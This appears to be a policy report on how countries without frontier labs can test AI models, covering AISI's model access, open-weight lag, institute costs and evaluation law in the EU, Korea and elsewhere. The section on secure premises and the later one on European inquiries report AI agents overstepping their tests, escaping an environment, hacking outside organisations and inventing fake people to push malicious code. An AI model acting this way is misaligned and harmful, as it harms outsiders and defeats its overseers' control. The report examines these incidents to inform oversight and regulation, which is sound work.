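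The British institute got more access than the public terms suggest. By late July it was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters against hacking switched off. Evidently, an ally with a trusted laboratory could get this kind of access, which was closed to almost all other foreigners.

### The British institute shut out in September

That privilege lasted until the autumn. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, and said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month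 that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. The company said publicly only that it was working with the American government to reach more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. According to Stan, an administration official explained the policy to Politico by saying that the companies are American and that the White House had followed the same policy for earlier frontier models. The government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

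There is some logic in this, because if a new model can find flaws in widely used software, whoever gets it first can fix their own systems first. But every other country stays exposed for longer, and countries that import all their AI would presumably get the model last.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. The gap must have been longer for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had withheld that model before Politico's report. On 12 October the British AI minister confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

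AISI kept working in the meantime. On 28 September it published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, so it evidently had access to at least one of the newest systems. It could presumably also have used Opus 5.5 as an ordinary customer, with the filters on. But it lost the chance to examine new models early and on special terms.

The episode is discouraging for other countries. Britain is a close American ally with a large technical team and three years of useful results, yet it lost its access after a request from one White House office. A British law requiring access would have helped only partly, because Anthropic would then have faced contradictory instructions from two governments, and its staff and most of its computers are subject to American law. The European Union has the legal power to demand access, but it also has a far larger market than Britain.

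Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on testing models before release. They suggest that it do more research on how to verify claims about AI and how to identify and trace agents. They also think the institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. A Brookings essay similarly advises African testers to develop expertise that developers need and lack, such as testing in African languages, so that companies have a reason to give them access. One African researcher interviewed for the essay had met with scepticism when asking for access to models.

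### Open-weight models as a fallback

Once an institute has downloaded a model, no one can take it back. How much a country can learn from downloadable models depends partly on how far they lag behind closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measured the gap in hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that would need an expert with ten years' experience. It also tested the models on simulated networks. One of these requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

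GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models it tested in 2025. It is less confident in the seven-month figure because it has few simulated networks and many short tasks.

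CAISI, the American institute, tested more broadly and reached a compatible result. It judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

A country that could test only open models would see roughly what closed models could do six months earlier. Its institute could still use open models to train staff, check its methods, and learn which kinds of attack will soon be cheap and widely available. It could also thoroughly examine any open model that a ministry intends to use and keep the exact version it approved, since the developer can't alter a downloaded copy.

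The method works poorly as a warning system because closed models have had an ability for months by the time testers find it in an open one. The lag is also an average over a period of fairly steady progress. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautions that the earlier lag does not predict how soon open models will match them. Its figures cover only hacking and may not hold for other areas, such as medical advice in Kiswahili.

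A tester also cannot infer a closed model's safeguards from an open one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only months behind the frontier on capability but far behind on safety. Anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies. If a clinic's chatbot runs on a closed model, a tester can learn almost nothing from testing GLM-5.2 about whether the chatbot will refuse to disclose a patient's records.

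The supply of open models is not guaranteed either. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of its next model because people might use it for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. As open models become more capable, their developers and governments will have more reason to withhold new ones. An institute should therefore download the models it may need while their weights are still available.

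### Why tests need secure premises

An institute that obtains a powerful model also takes responsibility for what the model does during testing. In summer 2026, agents in a test by the British institute, AISI, caused problems for people unconnected with the institute. Sources date the incident to either July or August. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and AISI's security team noticed on 28 July. According to Cyber Daily, the institute published its account on 4 August.

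AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which staff compared two simulated networks by having seven models try to solve a security challenge on them. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 was responsible for the other nine, about one in five of the 43 runs that used it.

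In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because someone was vigilant.

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters to see the models' full ability. AISI had judged this setup acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but agents overstepped in other runs with sound instructions too. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood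 that the people were real.

Nobody had built a system to monitor the test itself, so the agents' activity was discovered when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. With help from the national cyber security agency, it restricted internet access, introduced monitoring that can block an agent while it runs, and began checking that each task can be solved as intended. On 1 October the institute announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. The pause had lasted about two months, much longer than the White House's restriction.

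Newer models may need more supervision. In its September evaluation, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Test environments can also reveal more than their builders expect. In an exercise AISI described in April 2026, an agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of its recent research.

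If a well-staffed institute with its own security team can miss this for three days, a new one should be careful about which tests it runs. It can leave the most dangerous ones to others and still test chatbots that only answer questions, since these cannot contact anyone. It can also test agents with simulated tools, as in Singapore's fraud tasks, on machines with no internet connection. A developer is also unlikely to give a model without filters to an institute that cannot show how it would contain the model.

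### The smallest useful institute

No government has published a specification for a minimal testing institute, but Britain's institute offers a rough guide to the staff needed. It had about 30 researchers when it first published test results on hacking, chemistry, biology and agents. A country that tested only the products its own public services use would need fewer.

A dozen people could probably run a national testing institute: four or five engineers, three specialists in local languages and in fields such as medicine, a statistician, two people for security and computing, a director, and someone to negotiate with developers and regulators. Clinicians and other reviewers could work part-time. If $10 million pays for about three dozen staff and their equipment, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard's averages suggest, a dozen would cost a little over $3 million a year. Lower local salaries might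 reduce the cost, although good engineers can often find work abroad.

Fees for using models are a small part of the total cost. By AISI's figures, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with a leading closed model of early 2026, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten runs with the closed model would cost $850, and the 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, all using their full allowance of text, would add around $740 at the same average price. An institute that already had the tasks and the people to run them could therefore repeat the core of AISI's comparison on one closed model for about $1,600. The newest models may well cost more.

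Having its own computers would cost an institute much more, but it needs them mainly for private tests of open models and can rent them at first. Many African researchers lack even rented hardware. In a survey of data scientists cited by Brookings, 1% had specialised processors on site, 4% paid for them through a cloud service, and the rest used ordinary laptops or free services. Sub-Saharan countries also average 87 power cuts a year, so an institute there would need backup power or machines hosted elsewhere.

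A new testing institute could save money by joining an existing body. Several African countries have teams that respond to computer security incidents, though Segun and colleagues note that none of these teams hosts an AI safety office. Such a team already has secure rooms and staff on call, and is used to handling confidential reports. Besides Inspect, AISI has released other parts of its testing software and tools for building sandboxes, which would spare a new institute some engineering.

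On this scale, Kenya could test the health chatbot in Kiswahili through its ordinary interface, examine any open model a ministry wanted to adopt, and repeat both tests after every update. For more access to a closed model, it would have to ask the developer and perhaps the US government.

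## What the law requires, and of whom

Kenya's institute could show that a health chatbot misses too many urgent cases in Kiswahili, but clinics could keep using it and the developer could ignore the result unless a law or contract required them to act. Schwab and colleagues looked for such requirements in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier lab, from Kenya and Peru to Japan and the European Union. Nearly all had written rules on general-purpose AI, but most of these rules are voluntary.

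### How the survey counted the rules

Five researchers searched for laws, decrees, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They kept the 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed a risk specific to these models, such as people losing control of them. They then extracted every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each of the 382 provisions, they noted who had the duty, whether it was legally binding and the consequences of ignoring it. They also recorded where a full search had found nothing, to distinguish countries with no rule from countries that had not been checked. An expert on each jurisdiction reviewed the results.

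The survey is still a working paper, and it gives every provision equal weight, so a vague section of a national strategy counts as much as an article backed by heavy fines. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the rest of the world. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why EU law covers them most fully. Language models proposed the coding for about 80% of the records, including some that the team translated from languages such as Korean and Arabic, though a researcher checked every one.

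The survey also covers only what the documents require. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", even though it has no legal force. A count of binding provisions is zero for Japan and does not include this pressure.

### Many rules on evaluation, few duties

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The European Union has 26 of them and Brazil 18, while half the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own at national level. Much of the binding law forbids particular uses of AI. Brazil's electoral court, for example, regulates people who distribute AI-made campaign material. Authorities can usually enforce such a ban only after someone has broken it, whereas a developer can test a model's abilities before release.

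Rules on evaluation are much weaker than the average. The survey found 136 in sixteen jurisdictions, and only six are binding. Two of these set up evaluation bodies without requiring any evaluations. A third requires Brazilian courts to have the impact assessments of their AI systems audited, and under a fourth the European Commission checks certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on the market. The survey counts the remaining two as duties on the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, though the Korean one is doubtful.

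The rules also leave most of the checking to the regulated party. Of the 136 provisions, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Independent assessments usually happen when a product needs a certificate, and seldom while a developer is still building the model.

Most of the provisions specify a kind of test but no pass mark. Safety testing is the most common kind, with 21 provisions, and nearly all of these omit the benchmark, the threshold and the result that would count as failure. A supplier whose chatbot missed 24 of 400 urgent messages could comply with such a rule just by running the test. Tests aimed at the gravest risks are rare. Only two provisions mention measuring how much a model adds to a person's existing ability to do something such as make a weapon. Only four, all from India and the Australian state of New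 South Wales, concern whether people can stop or override a system.

Lawmakers can leave such numbers to a decree, which a ministry or regulator can update as testing methods change. But only six of the 101 documents are binding secondary rules of this kind, and only one of those, in Korea, implements a general AI law.

Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on assessing large-scale risks require the assessor to share the result with a named authority, so even a thorough assessment may never reach anyone with the power to act on it.

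### Four approaches to evaluation

Schwab and colleagues group the jurisdictions that do have evaluation rules into four families.

| Approach | Main examples | Who evaluates | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duty on the developer | European Union | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Orders and fines |
| The state as evaluator | United Kingdom, Japan, Canada | A government body, with the developer's agreement | Advice or publication |
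| Published methods | Singapore, India | Whoever decides to use them | Nothing compulsory |
| Borrowed authority | Australia, United Arab Emirates | Public agencies and supervised firms | Action by the buyer or the supervisor |

Under the second approach, the government takes on the duty to test, but no developer is required to give it a model. Canada also has a voluntary code for developers, but a Canadian expert told the researchers that it has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it. Japan has more leverage over suppliers because its purchasing rules require testing, though these rules apply only to companies that sell to the government.

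Singapore has published some of the world's most detailed testing methods, but its only firm commitment is that the government itself will test frontier models. In 2025, a committee on AI in finance in India recommended red-teaming and independent audits, which remain recommendations.

Governments in the fourth group use powers an authority already had for other reasons, such as a central bank's power over banks. New South Wales requires its own agencies to complete an assessment that asks whether people can shut a system down without resistance and whether it shows deception or self-preservation. An agency that buys a closed model will struggle to answer these questions without the developer's help.

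In all four groups, the people who can test and the people who can punish mostly work in different institutions. The survey lists 144 public bodies that have a role in governing general-purpose AI. Nearly half have enforcement powers, but most of those that do are ministries and regulators that existed long before they took on AI. Of the 31 bodies created specially for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner whose office would exist only if a bill passed. Of these four, only the AI Office evaluates models.

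A testing institute does not necessarily need the power to fine anyone, as long as someone with the power to act receives its bad results and has to respond. A country could require its institute to report failures to, say, the medicines regulator, and require the regulator to answer within a fixed time. Schwab and colleagues see the gap as one of legal authority, which a government can close without waiting for an international agreement.

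Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier labs should regulate how people use AI and leave developers alone. The survey found that most of them already do roughly this. Outside the EU and Korea, almost none of their binding rules apply to a model before its developer releases it. In practice, this approach currently includes very few binding requirements to evaluate anything.

### The duties and powers in the EU's AI Act

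The AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, the law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. The Commission can also designate other models. If a model exceeds the threshold, its developer may argue under Article 52 that the model is an exception and does not pose such a risk. The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

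Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming), to find and reduce risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The law sets no score that a model must reach and does not require the developer to use an outside tester.

A developer can show that it has complied by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter turns the Act's short duties into detailed steps. It lists the risks a company should examine, including major accidents, disruption of critical services, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the Code applies only to companies that sign it, and a 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, removed the Commission's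 power to give such a code general validity. Following the Code also does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Under the Act, only following official technical standards does, and none yet exist for these models. A company that refuses to sign must still evaluate its model under Article 55, but it can prove that it did so in another way.

The Commission's powers come in three stages:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from the developer.
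2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for example if the documents do not settle whether the developer has complied. It can ask for access through a programming interface or for the source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with yearly sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

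The AI Office, unlike Britain's institute, has a right of access to models, but it may not have enough staff to use its powers fully. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that it is under-resourced, which might leave developers to lead in interpreting the Code. The Office has hired outside help, including the American evaluation organisation METR, which supports its work on loss of control.

### What European rules do for other countries

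A country outside the EU has no right to use these powers, but it might still benefit from them. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over how much. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write better documentation for Europe. European privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Extra paperwork for one region costs little by comparison. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the Code apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so the Code would become the worldwide minimum for the companies that signed it.

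Each argument applies to a different kind of measure. If a developer discovers during European testing that its model can help someone make a weapon, and retrains the model, Kenyans get the safer version too. If the developer only sends a report to the AI Office, Kenyans gain nothing unless the Office passes it on. The European rules also don't cover whether a model gives sound medical advice in Kiswahili, because they concern risks on a much larger scale.

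### The first European inquiries

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both developers had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

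Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

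It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. The exemption makes sense for a university trying out an idea. But if it also covers a large developer's tests of a powerful agent, the Commission may be unable to act when a test accidentally harms outsiders before the model goes on sale.

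The inquiries also test Leicht's view that European enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The AI Office has shown that it will ask questions and reject a voluntary answer it finds inadequate, but not yet that it will fine an American company or order a model off the market.

### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea passed its Framework Act on AI in December 2024, and the law took full effect on 22 January 2026. The most detailed English account is *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026). Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who has campaigned to change the law, translates the main articles and describes how the Ministry of Science and ICT altered their effect through its decree and guidelines.

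The Act applies to "AI business operators", which include companies that develop AI and companies that offer products built on it. The strictest safety duty, in Article 32, covers only the most powerful systems, which must meet all three conditions in the ministry's decree: their training used at least 10²⁶ operations, they use state-of-the-art technology, and their risks could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. According to Park, no Korean model reaches the computing threshold, and only a few American ones probably do. The duty therefore falls only on foreign developers for now, which shows that a country without a frontier lab can at least try to impose safety requirements on them.

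The operator of such a system has to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and submit the results to the minister.

| | EU AI Act | Korean Framework Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations, enough for a presumption of risk | 10²⁶ operations, plus two further conditions |
| Developer's main duty | Evaluate the model, with adversarial testing | Assess and reduce risks, and submit the results |
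| Regulator's strongest order | Withdraw or recall the model | Suspend the activity |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Enforcement | Inquiries under way in December 2026 | One-year grace period from January 2026 |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's strictest rules but not Korea's. The Korean fine is also far too small to influence a frontier developer. The ministry's power to order a company to correct or suspend its conduct could matter much more, because a suspension would lose the company its Korean customers.

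Korea requires large foreign operators to appoint a local representative so that it has someone to deal with. This applies to companies with yearly sales of at least 1 trillion won, AI sales of at least 10 billion won or an average of a million Korean users, and to any company already fined under the Act. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, argues that size is a poor measure of risk and that the law should treat foreign and domestic suppliers alike. But a regulator needs a local address to send its orders to, and a foreign company is less likely to have one.

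The ministry is suspending fines for the first year and will investigate only serious matters, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Most of the law was therefore not tested in practice in 2026.

### How Korea narrowed the rest of its law

The Act has a second set of duties for "high-impact" AI, which it defines by use. These uses include medical devices, drinking water, hiring, loans and marking schoolchildren's work. Operators must have a risk management plan, assign people to oversee the AI and keep records of what they have done. But they need only "endeavor" to assess the AI's effect on people's fundamental rights.

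Critics feared that the Act would duplicate existing rules, and the ministry used its guidelines to narrow the category. Hiring software now counts only if it is fully automated, and a healthcare service counts only if medical staff cannot actively intervene. These duties would therefore probably not apply to a health chatbot if a nurse could step in. The ministry noted that few current uses qualify apart from highly automated cars.

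The ministry also excluded organisations that only use AI in their business. A company that screens job applicants with bought software therefore counts as a "user" whom the supplier must protect, although the company decides how to use the software and the applicants bear the consequences. Park considers this a basic error. The exclusion matters especially to countries that import AI, since they can rarely reach the developer.

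A presidential council has since called for amendments. Park wants the law to clearly separate the roles of developers and users and rely more on international industry standards. ITIF wants regulators to test whether systems achieve the intended results, which it contrasts with "box-ticking paperwork".

### Whether Korea requires developers to test

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They write in their abstract that none does, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty.

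The Korean law supports the abstract, since government help with certification does not in itself oblige companies to get certified. In the English version listed under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the heading of Article 30 is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while the headings of the next two articles, on transparency and safety, begin with "Obligation". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a law firm's guide, also refers to support for organisations' own verification and certification.

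The binding duty is in Article 32, which covers the most powerful systems. The article will probably lead to some testing, since a developer could hardly assess the risks of such a system without it. But it does not name a test, require an outside tester or set a passing result. Red-teaming appears only as good practice in guidelines that accompany the decree, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

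Korea therefore requires the largest developers to assess their risks and report to the government, which is more than any other country in the survey has achieved on its own. But it does not require them to run a particular kind of evaluation. Of the survey's six binding provisions on evaluation, only Article 55 of the EU's AI Act clearly requires the company that built the model to do so.

### Newer laws and unfinished bills

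The survey covers only twenty jurisdictions, so countries outside it may have binding duties. Vietnam's general AI law, passed on 10 December 2025, took effect on 1 March 2026. Park groups it with laws like Korea's that apply one set of rules across many uses of AI. But a general AI law does not necessarily require anyone to evaluate general-purpose models. Peru has had one since 2023, with detailed regulations in force since January 2026, yet Schwab and colleagues found no Peruvian provision on evaluating such models.

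Four countries in the survey have drafted laws that would place binding evaluation duties on developers. None had passed by 30 July 2026.

- Brazil's bill dates from 2023. The Senate has approved it, and the Chamber of Deputies is reviewing it. It would oblige developers to assess risks, and it includes duties to report incidents.
- Chile's bill has been before Congress since 2024. Park records that the Chamber of Deputies approved it and sent it to the Senate. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to go further in its present form. Universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.
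- Nigeria's bill, from November 2025, covers the digital economy as a whole. A regulator would accredit auditors of AI systems, and the minister would publish a yearly report on compliance.
- Kenya's bill, from February 2026, was in a parliamentary committee. It too would provide for accredited auditors, and it would create the AI commissioner with enforcement powers.

Schwab and colleagues point out that these countries are drafting stricter rules than Japan or Singapore, and that most of them have smaller AI industries. They leave open whether a large industry makes governments more cautious about regulating. Another possible reason is that a government gives up little by drafting a bill, and the difficult choices come in passing it and applying it to a foreign company.

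In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Korean government not to require outside certification or verification. Park writes that the government considered such requests carefully because of its alliance with the United States, the risk of trade disputes and its need for American technology. Kenya would face similar pressure with a much smaller market.

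Kenya's institute can already test a chatbot. The bill would still add a power the country lacks, because a commissioner could act on the result, at least against local suppliers and clinics.

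## Compliance evidence and independent checkers

A Kenyan commissioner with the power to act against a supplier would also need evidence the supplier could not easily dispute. European law describes such evidence in the most detail, but several steps between that law and a test result are missing.

### Following one requirement through the EU's AI Act

Besides its rules on general-purpose models, the AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use. One such use is emergency triage, or deciding which patients need care first. A company that offered the Kenyan ministry's chatbot in Europe would probably have to meet Article 15, which requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. To be robust, a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Digital Omnibus has postponed this duty to December 2027, but suppliers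 can already see what they will have to prove.

A technical standard would normally turn such a phrase into a procedure. The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in general. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status overview from Luxembourg, lists no European standard devoted to robustness among the main ones published or in draft. For now, the supplier would have to devise its own test.

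It could make an altered copy of each of the ministry's 400 urgent messages, with the spelling mistakes, missing words and mixed languages that patients really use. Suppose the chatbot misses 24 of the originals (6%) and 44 of the altered copies (11%). It misses 18 messages in both versions, 6 only in the original and 26 only in the altered version.

Each altered message is paired with its original, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the pairs whose results differ. If *b* messages fail only when altered, *c* fail only in the original and *n* is the total number of pairs, the increase in the failure rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. Here the increase is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 7.7. Two unrelated sets of 400 messages would have given a wider interval, from about 1 to 9 points.

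The supplier now knows that spelling mistakes make the chatbot less reliable. It still doesn't know whether the chatbot is "as resilient as possible", because neither the law nor a standard sets a maximum. A supplier that had chosen a limit of 2 points would have to record a failure, while one that had chosen 8 could record a pass.

Annex IV of the Act requires a technical file with the test procedures, data, measures and logs, plus reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. For this kind of use, the supplier checks its own conformity, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. An independent notified body takes part only if another law, such as the one on medical devices, requires it. The supplier must keep the file for ten years, and national authorities can demand it. But the supplier does not have to send it to them beforehand, so it can sign the declaration without any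 outsider having read the file.

Developers of general-purpose models who sign the Code of Practice report on their models' risks, safeguards and any external evaluations, and keep detailed records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### European standards in 2026

An official standard would give suppliers a legal advantage as well as a test procedure. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a system built to a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. An authority that disagrees then has to show why.

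In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, to deliver these standards by April 2025. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to save time. If a draft does well in consultation, they publish it without the usual final vote and address the comments in the next edition.

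By July 2026, Luxembourg's list showed one of the central standards, EN 18286 on company quality management, as published. The standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias were still drafts, and CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) had gone out for comment only in May. No standard on the list covers general-purpose models.

Even EN 18286 may not yet create the legal presumption. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) calls it harmonised and gives 14 October 2026 as its effective date. But the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marked it "Not Harmonized" after the approval vote in June. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the label changes only if the Commission reviews the published text and decides to list it.

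Part of the delay comes from the state of the science. NIST's *Outline* for a future standard on AI testing put specific test methods in an appendix, partly because some are not mature enough for the main text. A country that waits for Europe to finish will therefore wait longest for the tests themselves, which it needs most.

### Linking benchmarks to legal articles

Researchers from ETH Zurich and two partners tried to fill this gap without waiting for the standards. Their software, COMPL-AI, derives technical requirements from the AI Act's text and attaches public benchmarks to each. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks in the suite. One of the robustness benchmarks is the BoolQ Contrast Set, in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question. The set's makers changed the questions or passages slightly, usually so that the right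 answer changed too. A model that relies on familiar wording tends to repeat the old answer.

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) ran its suite on twelve language models and found none fully compliant. It could not assess some requirements at all. Researchers do not understand explainability well enough to measure it, and the available privacy benchmarks were inadequate.

A regulator could not have fined anyone on the basis of these scores. They measure models against the researchers' own reading of the Act, while Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, and a language model may have no high-risk use until somebody builds it into such a system. The twelve models are also long out of date. Newer models answer short reading questions much more reliably, so the 2024 scores are no guide to the models a ministry would buy today. Better models do not solve the problem of requirements that have no valid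 test.

Lawyers and engineers in a country like Kenya could still use the method's structure, replacing the European articles with Kenyan law and the BoolQ questions with patient messages in Kiswahili. They would have to defend each link between a legal provision and a benchmark, because a supplier that failed would challenge the weakest one.

### Mapping one framework to another

A supplier that sells in several countries faces several sets of requirements, and governments have published tables, often called crosswalks, that show where these overlap. Singapore and the United States mapped AI Verify to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, in 2023. Singapore later added a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. For example, a supplier that runs a robustness test for AI Verify can reuse the result to support NIST's call to show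 that a system is valid and reliable, and the ISO/IEC requirement to define how the organisation verifies its systems.

In March 2026, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), a voluntary group of 66 countries and regions, planned more mappings, which would compare the G7's code of conduct with guidance from ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, and with members' own frameworks. A South Korean school is helping to lead the work.

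Mappings between frameworks save paperwork, but two frameworks can match on every line even if neither limits how many urgent cases a system may miss. A mapping can also hide differences in legal force. If Kenya made a test compulsory, a supplier that had not run it could not comply by citing a similar sentence in a voluntary American guide.

### Certifying a company or testing its product

Some AI suppliers advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001. Before issuing one, an auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The auditor reads records and interviews staff, but does not have to test the product on patient messages. A supplier could therefore hold a valid certificate while its chatbot missed 11% of urgent messages that contain spelling mistakes.

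Such a certificate still has some value. A well-run company is more likely to notice that an update has made its chatbot worse, and a test of one version cannot show whether anyone will monitor the next. EN 18286 has the same strengths and limits because it also covers the company's management. A buyer needs both evidence about the company's management and test results for the product.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that findings from product evaluations should apply only to a defined service, with its version, users, permitted uses and working conditions on record, and never to a developer, a family of models or a brand. The same model might need no independent check when it drafts emails but need one when it screens job applicants.

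Dubai has examples of both approaches. The city's AI centre awards its AI Seal, launched in 2025, to companies in six grades based on their contribution to the local AI economy. Government bodies are supposed to contract only with holders of the seal, but it does not establish that any product is safe. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, comes closer to checking products. Since 2023 its data protection rules have allowed autonomous systems to carry out high-risk processing of personal data only if they meet the commissioner's audit and certification requirements.

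### Sandboxes and public testing facilities

Small suppliers often cannot tell what evidence a regulator will accept. In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests its system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authority. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox, alone or with others. At the end, the authority writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. A company that follows the plan in good faith will not be fined for breaching the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms.

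The EU also co-funds four networks of testing facilities, for health, farming, manufacturing and cities. These provide equipment, data and specialists. The supplier of a triage chatbot could have the health network test it in hospital-like conditions, and could use a sandbox to learn how the authority interprets Article 15. Neither replaces the conformity assessment.

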